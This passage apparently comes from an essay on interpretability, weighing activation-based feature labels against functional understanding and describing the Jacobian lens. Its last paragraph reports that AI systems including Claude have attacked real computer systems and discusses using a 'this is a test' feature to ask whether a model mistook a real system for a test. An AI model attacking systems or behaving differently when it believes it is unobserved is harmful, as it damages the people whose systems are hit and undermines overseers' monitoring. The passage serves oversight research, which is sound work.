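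This is a strong reply to the view that interpretability research must wait for a theory of function. An alarm that works is useful whether or not training selected the feature behind it. The reply is a weaker reason to ignore how the model uses the feature. A signal that merely correlates with refusal or deception may stop doing so when the inputs change, and an intervention can show whether the model depends on it. In Anthropic's test with similar-looking features, labels based on what activated a feature predicted its effects poorly, so even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to look at a feature's consumers.

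Some recent tools are designed to interpret an activation partly by its likely effects. One is the Jacobian lens, which researchers use to read concepts from a model's middle layers. It uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the lens in *Circuits Updates* (October 2026). They judged their version better because it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps that the model used in its reasoning.

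Researchers also want to make some claims that a predictive label cannot support. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems, and that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking". Investigators might find that a feature labelled "this is a test" was active during such an attack. If the label means only that the feature is usually active in tests, its activity shows that the situation had something in common with tests. The investigators can say that the model mistook a real system for a test only if the feature wrongly represented the situation as a test. Wentworth and Petersen's challenge applies here too, because investigators could never identify the mistake using a label chosen to fit every case in which the feature is active.
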